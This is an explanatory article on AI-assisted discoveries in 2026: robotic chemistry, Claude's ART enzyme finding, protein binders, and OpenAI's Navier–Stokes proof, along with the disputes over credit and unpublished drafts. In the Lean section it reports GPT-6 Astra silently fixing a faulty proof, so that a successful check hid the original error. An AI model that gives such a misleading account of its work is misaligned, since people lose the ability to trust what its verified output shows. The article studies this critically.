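A-Lab's products were powders, which its software identified by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged, and the software compares the measured pattern with the one expected for the predicted material. Suppose two metals alternate in a regular order in the predicted crystal, but the furnace produces a known crystal with the same metals mixed at random. Most of the peaks will be in the same places. The regular order would add only a few weak peaks, which are easy to lose in a noisy measurement, so the software can misidentify the known crystal as the new one. The critics thought that many of A-Lab's supposed discoveries were known, disordered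 compounds of this kind.

The fault was in the verifier, so more experiments would only have produced more false discoveries. The robots themselves may have done what the programmers intended.

Maria's laboratory has an easier question to answer, because a molecule that has lost its NH group is 15 units lighter, and a mass spectrometer can detect that difference without trouble. But molecules with the same atoms arranged differently weigh the same, so weight can't prove that the right carbon atoms have joined. Chemists usually check this with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the atoms connect. NMR needs more material than a tiny well provides, so someone has to make the compound again in a larger amount.

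### Slow and noisy tests

Maria planned the first 384 experiments in half an hour, and the laboratory took about a week to run and analyse them, so faster planning would have saved almost no time. The robots' speed wasn't the main limit either, because 384 reactions are about 3% of what the laboratory can run in a week. The rest of the time went on preparing ingredients, letting reactions finish, measuring the products and deciding what the measurements meant.

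An earlier project shows the same imbalance. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.4 had worked with Maria to improve the Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-driven reaction that drug chemists use to attach rings of carbon atoms to nitrogen. The system ran 10,080 reactions, which takes less than a week at full capacity. But Stan Kamil Jastrzębski, a co-founder of Molecule.one, wrote in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the project took three months from the first idea to the finished preprint.

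Noise makes the problem worse. A proof checker gives the same verdict on a proof every time, but a chemist who runs the same reaction twice gets two different yields (the yield is the share of the possible product that the reaction actually makes). Suppose one recipe truly yields 20% and another 25%, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The chance that the worse recipe looks better is

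P = Φ(−d√n / (σ√2))

where d is the true difference, σ the error, n the number of times the chemist runs each recipe, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With one run each, the chance of picking the wrong recipe is 24%. With four runs each it is 8%, and with nine it is just under 2%. So a fairly safe answer to this one question takes 18 experiments.

The best result among many recipes can also be misleading. If all 384 recipes on a plate truly yielded 20%, the highest reading would still be about 35% by chance. An agent that planned its next round around that reading would be relying on a chance result, which is a good reason to repeat a promising result first, as the chemists did in October.

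Small wells also produce errors that repetition does not remove. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* quotes Byrski's warning that yields measured at this scale tend to be lower than in larger runs. In the June project, the system found that TEMPO, a mild oxidising agent, raised the average yield from 16.6% to 25.2%. When chemists repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting compounds, they got higher yields for 11 of them, and more than double for eight. The main finding held, but an agent with access only to the robots could not have identified the three exceptions.

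Jastrzębski hopes that systems like this will one day run tens of thousands of rounds of experiments on their own and arrive at a science unlike ours. The October project completed three rounds in a month. At that rate, ten thousand rounds would take one laboratory almost 280 years. Many laboratories could work in parallel, except on rounds that depend on the result of the one before.

### How much the chemists contributed

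The chemists found the incompatible ingredients, confirmed the one success, and told the system what to change. Without them, the project might well have stopped at the first plate. The work would be hard to call autonomous research, and the preprint's title describes it as "near autonomous".

However, the chemists had reviewed the plan before the robots ran it and missed the problem too. They also had a success to follow up because the system had included an experiment without the bad pair. The chemists' diagnosis is the best evidence of a human contribution that the AI could not match, since Maria had analysed the same plate and they still had to find the cause.

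The system seems to have done a larger share of the work than earlier robotic laboratories, where people chose the reaction. C&EN's *AI-based robot uncovers general reaction conditions for Suzuki-Miyaura coupling* describes a closed-loop robotic system from 2022 that searched for conditions that suit many versions of one popular reaction. It often chose experiments that it predicted would fail, because failures also improved its predictions. Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* describes Flex-Cat, which tunes catalysts for making aldehydes.

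| System | What people chose | Automated experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki–Miyaura robot (2022) | The reaction and the range of conditions | 528 | Average yield of 46%, against 21% in the literature |
| Flex-Cat | The reaction, 16 catalyst ingredients and the desired products | 680 | Catalyst activity up more than 2.5-fold |
| GPT-5.4 and Maria (June 2026) | A list of reaction types, one of which to improve | 10,080 | Average yield up from 16.6% to 25.2% |
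| Gemini 4 Argon and Maria (October 2026) | A new reagent and a one-pot method | At least 487 | A new one-pot process |

The first two systems optimised a measure that people had chosen, much as Tosca did with the stent. In the two 2026 projects, the AI also decided what was worth trying. According to Byrski, GPT-5.4 proposed both the Chan–Lam coupling and adding a mild oxidant. Four outside chemists agreed that the result was new enough to publish.

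It is unclear whether the AI found the October reaction faster than people would have. The closest human precedent is the Michigan project from 2021, in which Zirong Zhang, a chemist in Tim Cernak's laboratory, looked for a way to join amines and carboxylic acids by a carbon–carbon bond. According to *Researchers invent chemical reaction that could accelerate drug discovery*, she ran more than 1,300 failed reactions before one worked. Gemini and Maria had their first success within 384 reactions. But Zhang was looking for a different reaction, and Gemini and Maria could build on published work on nitrogen deletion. One success on one plate may also have been luck. To measure what the AI added, someone would have to give a few teams of chemists the same laboratory and brief for a month, some with the AI and some without.

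## An enzyme system in viruses, and who found it

Gemini and Maria had the stated purpose of finding a useful reagent and a one-pot method. Anthropic gave its Claude agents a vaguer task, which was to search public DNA data for interesting enzymes. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, describes a viral enzyme whose gene sits next to a long repeating pattern of DNA. The pattern is real, and Anthropic's scientists have since shown that it produces short pieces of RNA. But they don't know what the system does, and a biologist in Copenhagen says his group had already been studying it for four years.

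### Why a repeating pattern is interesting

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA, but enzymes called reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA. HIV uses one to insert its genes into human cells. Bacteria have many kinds and often use them to defend against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In *UG/Abi*, Mestre, Gao and colleagues described a very diverse family of these defensive enzymes.

CRISPR, another bacterial defence, relies on an array, a stretch of DNA in which one short sequence repeats. The gaps between the repeats are about 30 letters long and hold fragments of DNA from viruses that attacked the cell's ancestors. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into short guides, each carrying one fragment. A protein such as Cas9 picks up a guide and cuts any DNA that matches it. Biologists turned this into a gene-editing tool by designing their own guides.

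An array beside a reverse transcriptase might likewise supply the enzyme with a set of RNAs to work on. Anthropic called its find "array-associated reverse transcriptases", or ART. The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. Researchers had already identified the enzyme in a jumbo phage, a phage with an unusually large genome, according to Goel (2026) in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the array and the partner protein.

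ART only partly resembles CRISPR. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, a Czech report, says the gaps in ART arrays are 120 to 220 letters long, several times longer than in CRISPR. ART also has no nearby *cas* genes, which bacteria use to make Cas9 and its relatives.

### How the agents searched

Anthropic's scientists asked the agents for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases and gave them five example enzymes. They also told the agents to look for undescribed partner genes, because genes that work together are often side by side in bacteria and phages. The database contained 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins.

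The agents ran on a model called Claude Mythos 5. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. It took 949 agent sessions, which used an average of about 227,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents narrowed the data down in three stages:

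1. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases.
2. They looked at the neighbouring genes and scored 3,564 families of possible partners.
3. They wrote reports on the 19 most promising finds for people to review. Anthropic's announcement rounds this to 20.

SMARTmania reports that a supervising agent sent another agent to examine the DNA just before the genes of an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. That agent read the sequence as plain text, made up of the letters A, C, G and T. It called the region "spectacular" and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", although the instructions did not mention repeats. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report.

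Several evenly spaced copies of a sequence are very unlikely to arise by chance. In random DNA, even a 12-letter sequence has only a 1 in 4¹² chance, or about 1 in 17 million, of appearing at a given place. A simple program can also find repeats, if somebody thinks to run it on the right stretch of DNA. One that looks for CRISPR arrays might miss these, because it expects much shorter gaps. But repeats can also arise when a cell mistakenly copies part of its DNA twice, so even a real pattern may have no function.

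People did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these short RNAs also made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, so the phage probably has a use for them. The scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs.

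Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for a search like this. That seems plausible, and the agent deserves credit for following up something that wasn't in its instructions. But the instructions had pointed it to the DNA beside the enzymes, where the array was.

### A pattern without a function

A biologist criticized Anthropic's announcement in a widely shared post, arguing that finding clusters of odd genes and repeats is often the easy part (MIT Technology Review, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, 2026). The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary. He told CNN, in a report Scripps News carried in October, that they showed neither gene editing nor how the system works.

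Work on another reverse transcriptase shows how much can remain to be found. In 2024 the trade magazine GEN described how researchers worked out what one such enzyme does in the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. It binds to a short piece of RNA encoded next to its own gene and copies it round and round, producing a long strand of DNA with many copies of a 120-letter repeat. When a phage attacks, the cell completes the second strand of this DNA. This creates a working gene that was not in the genome before, and the new gene stops the cell from growing. The researchers had to compare infected and uninfected cells and sequence the DNA that the enzyme made, because nobody could have worked out this mechanism from what lies next to the enzyme's gene.

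ART may be harder to understand because it belongs to phages. Researchers commonly test whether a bacterial system is a defence by moving its genes into the laboratory bacterium *E. coli* and checking whether phages can still infect it. A phage's own system might instead help the phage take over a cell or keep out rival phages, and each possibility needs a different experiment.

In its defence, Anthropic points out that CRISPR also began as an odd repeat. Japanese researchers noticed it in *E. coli* in 1987, and twenty years passed before experiments showed that it protects bacteria against phages. Noticing a pattern can therefore lead to something important. But people remember the repeat that led to gene editing and forget the many that led nowhere, so the history of CRISPR is weak evidence about the odds for ART.

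Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that the enzyme system's function is unknown. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on X, writing that the company suspected a "new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon afterwards. The biological evidence supports a more modest view, like that of Feng Zhang, a CRISPR gene-editing pioneer who read the preprint. In NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*, he calls the link between the arrays and the enzymes "genuinely intriguing" and says it merits further investigation.

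### Mestre's claim

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen and first author of the *UG/Abi* paper, says the discovery was his. *The New York Times* reported his claim on 27 September, in a story reprinted as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* gives more details in Russian. Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified their associated RNAs more than a year ago. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says Claude found by itself.

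None of this work was public. But Mestre had used Claude for the last three years of his research and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes. He says in elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* that Claude also had access to his group's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

He also says more than Anthropic does about how the systems function. He calls them "jumbotrons" and classes them as retrons, in which a reverse transcriptase makes DNA from an RNA template that does not code for a protein. He says they are nothing like CRISPR, though they might allow several edits to a genome at once. If he is right, his group understood the system better than Anthropic did, but other biologists can't judge that until he publishes the evidence.

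Mestre may well have been first even if Claude never used his work. His dated drafts could show when he found the system, but not how Claude found it. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and told CNN, "I cannot demonstrate that." He thinks his material may have got into Claude's training data, but considers it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and directed the search more, than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest.

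Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre had not published his work, so the first statement does not contradict him. The other two answer the suspicion that his drafts leaked, but nobody outside the company can check whether those statements are true. A complete answer would also cover the folders and e-mails.

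The reply does not address how much people directed the search. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Researchers like these know which enzymes are worth searching for. That is a good reason to doubt the word "autonomously" in Anthropic's announcement, but it is not evidence that the researchers already knew about the array.

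elDiarioAR goes too far when it claims that the model could have got this information only from Mestre's private material. The phage genomes and the 2022 data were public. Two groups that study the same public data may well find the same thing, so the match itself is only weak evidence of copying.

The dispute was unresolved when CNN reported on it in October, and Anthropic did not answer CNN's request for comment. Mestre has said he will stop using Claude and move his work to open-source models. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools. A few weeks earlier, mathematicians had made a similar complaint about OpenAI over a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

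### New to whom?

Much of the argument about ART arises because people use "novel" in different senses. A result is new to a system if neither its training nor its instructions contained it, new to the literature if nobody has published it, and new to everyone if nobody has ever known it. For example, a schoolgirl who works out Pythagoras's theorem by herself has found something new only to her.

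On the available evidence, the ART array was new to the literature. If Mestre's account is correct, some people already knew of it. The two sides dispute whether it was new to Claude. The agent's literature search could not have settled either question, because it covered only published work.

A case from art history falls between these categories. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model that redesigned the stent, helped to attribute a sketchbook from 1808. The decisive fact had been in a footnote to a 2014 dissertation for twelve years, but nobody had connected it to the sketchbook.

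People have made discoveries of this kind without AI. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described what fish oil does to the blood, while others described the blood of patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. After reading both, he suggested that fish oil might help the patients. Language models should be good at finding such connections, since they can read far more than any specialist. The connections are also fairly easy to check, as long as the model cites its sources and doesn't rely on uncited ones it absorbed in training.

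### How to test whether a model worked independently

The question about Claude is a counterfactual one: would its agents have reported the array if Mestre had never shared his drafts? Nobody can rerun the past without them, but evidence can make one answer more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of copying after the evidence = odds before × P(E | copied) / P(E | independent)

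Here E is the evidence, and the fraction compares how likely it is under each explanation. Suppose E is the correct number of repeats in a genome. An independent agent would report the same number as one that had copied, so the fraction is close to 1 and E barely helps us distinguish the two explanations. Now suppose Mestre's draft contained a mistake and Claude's report repeated it. If a copying agent would repeat the mistake half the time and an independent one would make it once in a hundred times, the fraction is 50. Teachers who suspect cheating compare wrong answers for the same reason. The example is invented, and nobody has reported a mistake shared by the draft and the report.

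Several tests could provide better evidence than anyone has published so far:

- Outside auditors could search Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts, including the word "jumbotrons". A match would show that the drafts had reached the model. A failed search would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a paraphrase is easy to miss.
- Researchers could ask the model, without tools or DNA data, about details that appear only in the drafts. Correct answers would be hard to explain without a leak.
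- They could remove the repeats from some phage genomes and plant new ones in others, much as Starostina and colleagues shuffled the strain tables of the stent. An agent that reads the DNA should report the planted arrays and not the missing ones.
- Another company's model could run the same search. If it also found the array, the discovery would clearly have been possible from public data, though Claude might still have found it another way.
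- Anthropic could publish every prompt, earlier run and data-preparation step. This would test Mestre's preferred explanation, that people steered the search.

It would be simplest to repeat the search with a version of Claude from before Mestre began sharing his work. But he began about three years ago, and a model that old would probably be too weak to do it.

In the meantime, the agent's notes suggest that it was reading the DNA rather than reciting a draft, because they record it noticing the repeats in the raw letters and then measuring them. The notes are weaker evidence about why the supervising agent chose that stretch of DNA, because a model's account of which part of its training gave it an idea is unreliable.

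### Proteins that outside laboratories tested

Five weeks before the ART announcement, Anthropic published a biological result that is much easier to judge. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a protein and blocking it. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the designs and measured whether they bound. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and Claude had at least one success against 14 of 15 targets.

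Anthropic chose sixteen targets, but left one out of the results because the protein clumped together and stuck to everything. Most of the others are standard test cases, so Claude might have remembered published binders for them. Anthropic therefore included two targets from Adaptyv's most recent competitions and told Claude to check that all its designs were original. These precautions make recall a less likely explanation, though Claude also had internet access.

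Claude did not work out the shapes of these proteins by itself. It operated specialised AI models that protein engineers already use and that are publicly available:

1. Claude chose where on the target the binder should attach.
2. Structure-design models proposed shapes that might fit there.
3. Sequence-design models proposed chains of amino acids that should fold into those shapes.
4. Co-folding models predicted how each chain and the target would fit together.
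5. Claude revised the designs over several rounds and selected 30 per target for the laboratories.

People gave Claude about 30,000 tokens of instructions, or roughly 20,000 words, and a collection of papers. In the sessions that covered many targets at once, Claude had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, enough to run about 260 of them the whole time. During the runs, people only approved requests for access and kept the computers working.

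Anthropic compared the campaign's overall results with a typical success rate it calculated from Proteinbase, a public collection of protein designs. It compared the results for one target, a small protein called RBX1, with the entries in an Adaptyv competition.

| Test | Share of designs that bound | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 22.6% | 10–15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 26.7% | 10–15% |
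| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% | 10–15% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, RBX1 only | 40% | 3.7% |

Even with only thirty designs for RBX1, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 25% to 58%, far above 3.7%. Claude's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winner of the competition, which had 245 entries.

But neither baseline isolates Claude's contribution. The designs in Proteinbase come from many teams with different targets, tools and budgets, and competition entrants may have had much less computing power. A fairer test would give the same public models and the same number of chip-hours to human experts and to a simple script that runs the models in a fixed order. If the script did nearly as well as Claude, most of the success would be due to the specialised models.

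A successful design may also bind only weakly. Biochemists measure the strength of binding by the dissociation constant K, the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. At a concentration c, the occupied share is

c / (c + K)

At a concentration of 10 nanomoles per litre, a binder with a K of 10 nanomoles per litre occupies half of the target, while one with a K of 1,000 occupies about 1%. Claude produced binders with a K below 10 for at least six targets. Only three of its designs bound to BBF-14, a protein researchers had designed from scratch, and they did not bind very tightly. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was confirmed to bind.

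Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.8 overall, but not on TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation for which several expert groups have failed to design binders. Opus 4.8 designed several, while Mythos Preview failed. Anthropic doesn't know why.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that Anthropic reported these results itself. But Anthropic released its prompts, designs and measurements, so other researchers can make the same proteins and retest them. Repeating the design work is harder, because the company blocks protein design in its most capable public model to prevent misuse.

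The laboratories' measurements show that many of Claude's designs bind their targets, which is all they were designed to do, whereas no explanation of ART has yet been confirmed. The measurements do not show that a binder would change anything in a living cell, much less treat a disease. A drug developer would still have to find out whether the binder reaches its target in the body, how long it lasts there and what else it sticks to.

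## The Navier–Stokes proof

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas laboratories had to make Claude's protein designs before anyone knew whether they worked. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. Software has checked the proof, and mathematicians generally accept it, but they have learned little from it so far. A mathematician who was working on a related problem thinks OpenAI knew more about his unpublished work than it has admitted.

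### What it means for a fluid to blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, F = ma, to liquids and gases. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up what pushes the parcel: differences in the pressure p, friction with neighbouring parcels (ν is the viscosity), and an outside force f, such as stirring. The second equation requires as much fluid to flow into any small region as flows out.

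The term (u·∇)u makes the equations hard because it multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change from place to place. A swirl can therefore strengthen itself, while viscosity tends to smooth it out. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray showed that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether they always stay smooth. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, mathematicians settled the two-dimensional case decades ago. In three dimensions the main quantity they can control is the total energy, and controlling it does not rule out ever smaller and faster whirls.

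A much simpler equation shows what a finite-time singularity is. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, so dx/dt = x². Then x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds and 100 after 0.99, and has no finite value at one second. Exponential growth is different because the quantity is finite at every moment. In a fluid, a singularity means that the speed somewhere grows without limit within a finite time. Real water cannot do this, so the equations would no longer describe it.

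### Statements C and D

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, including this one. The mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote its official description, which lists four statements. A proof of any one of them would solve the problem.

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats in every direction |
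|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, the flow always stays smooth | A | B |
| With a smooth outside force, the flow can break down | C | D |

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system proved statements C and D of the problem, which are that smooth solutions can break down in infinite space (C) and in periodic space (D). In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and its total energy stays finite. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches, while its core shrinks and speeds up without limit.

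This is difficult because the force has to be smooth. Without that requirement, anyone could write down a flow that blows up and calculate the force needed to produce it. For example, we can add a force to the simple equation, so that dx/dt = x² + f. To get x = 2/(1 − t), we need f = −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. But to get x = 1/(1 − t) + (1 − t), we only need f = −3 − (1 − t)², which rises smoothly from −4 to −3 as t goes from 0 to 1, while x goes to infinity. Both dx/dt and x² become infinite, but their infinite parts cancel. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the terms of the Navier–Stokes equations cancel in a similar way.

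The simple equation also blows up without a force. OpenAI's proof leaves open whether a fluid can do the same. Statements A and C could both be true, because A is only about fluids that nothing pushes. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a preprint on how to search for an unforced singularity, argues that a construction relying on a force cannot provide what such a search needs.

### From a rumour to a proof

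OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, and they decided to try the model on all six that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

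The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. For the Navier–Stokes problem, the researchers asked some groups to prove A or B and others C or D, so the agents did not have to agree in advance on which answer was right.

The researchers also set some easier problems. One used the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that an Euler fluid can blow up with no outside force. The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the Millennium Problems, and they intervened in several ways:

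- They moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to this one and gave them the Euler solution.
- They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.
- They had Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, collect the most useful ideas from each group, and they put these into new prompts for the others.

The group that found the proof had received such prompts. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the result into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

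The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 780 million tokens for each page of the final 166-page paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that this would have cost $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices, and the attempts on all the problems together $15–20 million.

According to OpenAI, people supplied no mathematics during the run, but they decided which problem to assign to 10,000 agents and when groups should share ideas. An unfinished proof has no score, unlike the programs AlphaEvolve ranks, so a person or an AI has to judge which partial ideas are promising. People and Codex shared that job in this run. The full set of prompts would show how much each contributed.

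The agents also had a strategy to build on. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society calls the result a milestone but notes that it closely follows an approach by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the idea of using a force to produce a singularity. "We're a little bit in shock," Córdoba said in Howlett (2026), *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mathematicians had thought for some time that the problem was close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone expected it to be the next Millennium Problem solved.

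### What Lean checks

For example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even can be written in a form that a computer can handle: if a = 2k and b = 2m for whole numbers k and m, then a + b = 2n for some whole number n. The proof takes n = k + m, and Lean checks that 2k + 2m equals 2(k + m). Lean would reject a proof that took n = k × m instead.

If the person who typed in the theorem accidentally allowed n to be a fraction, the theorem would hold for any two numbers, since 3 + 4 = 2 × 3.5. Lean would accept a proof of it, because the proof would be valid. Only a person who knew what "even" means would notice that the theorem was no longer about even numbers.

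The same thing could happen with a Millennium Problem. If somebody formalized statement C but forgot to require a smooth force, an agent could "solve" it by choosing a flow that blows up and calculating the force. People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which is much less work than reading the proof.

In November 2026 the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, showed how thorough such a check can be when they certified another AI-assisted proof, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced with Claude. The proof concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Problem about prime numbers. 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese report, describes four steps. First, the checkers confirmed that the statement came from Mathlib, where experts had already reviewed it. Dozens of researchers then compiled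 the code independently, and two separate tools compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with the standard one. Finally, several independent programs checked the logic, to guard against a fault in Lean itself.

Lean also doesn't check whether a proof written in English is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. They asked the model to write this proof in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the code. Anyone who saw only the successful check might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

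Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, which makes the theorem weaker. The paper and the Lean code also differ on a bound on the pressure, in both the result and the argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem, but that the paper still needs the same scrutiny as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

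They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, so no program can translate every text faithfully. A mathematician can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as they did themselves.

Formalising long proofs in Lean used to be so laborious that few mathematicians tried it. The comments on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) include an estimate that formalising this one by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, or about 64 years of full-time work for one person. If that is even roughly right, formalising it in 17 hours is a remarkable result in itself.

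### Where the proof stands

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, says the Lean code compiles as expected. He told NPR that the community seems to agree that the proof is correct. OpenAI has published the code, so anyone can repeat the check.

The Clay Mathematics Institute is more cautious. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) of 11 September welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled" but described the institute's own process as "deliberately unhurried". The institute considers a solution only when at least two years have passed since its qualifying publication and mathematicians have generally accepted it, so it could not award a prize before late 2028. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the money. By early December the institute had not decided how to treat AI-assisted proofs. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules come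 from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was discussing the Riemann hypothesis, but the same rules apply to Navier–Stokes.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a Navier–Stokes fluid can blow up with no outside force, which would settle the unforced question. If they are right, they have proved more than OpenAI did, because a force of zero is also a smooth force. But one step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper two days later, so nobody outside the team could fully check the proof.

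### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also the source of the rumour that prompted OpenAI to start work. They had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, summarises Buckmaster's public statement, which dates their breakthrough to 15 August. They had found that an Euler fluid can blow up under a smooth force. When they learned that OpenAI was working on a similar problem, they hurried to release their results. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, notes that they included Lean proofs, while OpenAI had only described its own proof to reporters. OpenAI released its paper and code soon afterwards.

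Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether its model had seen them. By his account, the company answered that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked about training. He also says OpenAI offered him a role in writing up its result but refused to include Alpöge, who works for a competitor. In his original statement, he said he was not making an accusation. He later told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that "they" had known more than they let on, and said "they" might mean the agents.

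OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. In September it added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that a later internal investigation found that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". Outsiders cannot check this, as with Mestre's complaint against Anthropic.

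The mathematics gives only limited evidence about whether the agents worked independently. The two Euler results differ in that OpenAI's fluid needs no force, and OpenAI says it used a quite different method. That is some evidence that the agents worked independently on Euler, but Howlett reports that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. However, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published the main idea, and the agents could read stored web pages, so both teams could easily have taken it from that published work.

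OpenAI says the pair did influence its work in one way, because the company started after hearing the rumour. The rumour was wrong, since the pair had solved a forced Euler problem, not a Millennium Problem. Still, hearing that a very hard problem had been solved made it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars on similar ones. Researchers have always benefited from such gossip, but no university department could have acted on it with 10,000 agents within hours.

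The dispute also matters to mathematicians who don't work on fluids. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the underlying question is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. At a conference in Heidelberg a week after the announcement, Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, spoke of "predatory behavior" and compared it to colonial powers seizing territory. The European Mathematical Society raised a milder concern, that no one outside OpenAI can use its model.

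### What mathematicians have learned from it

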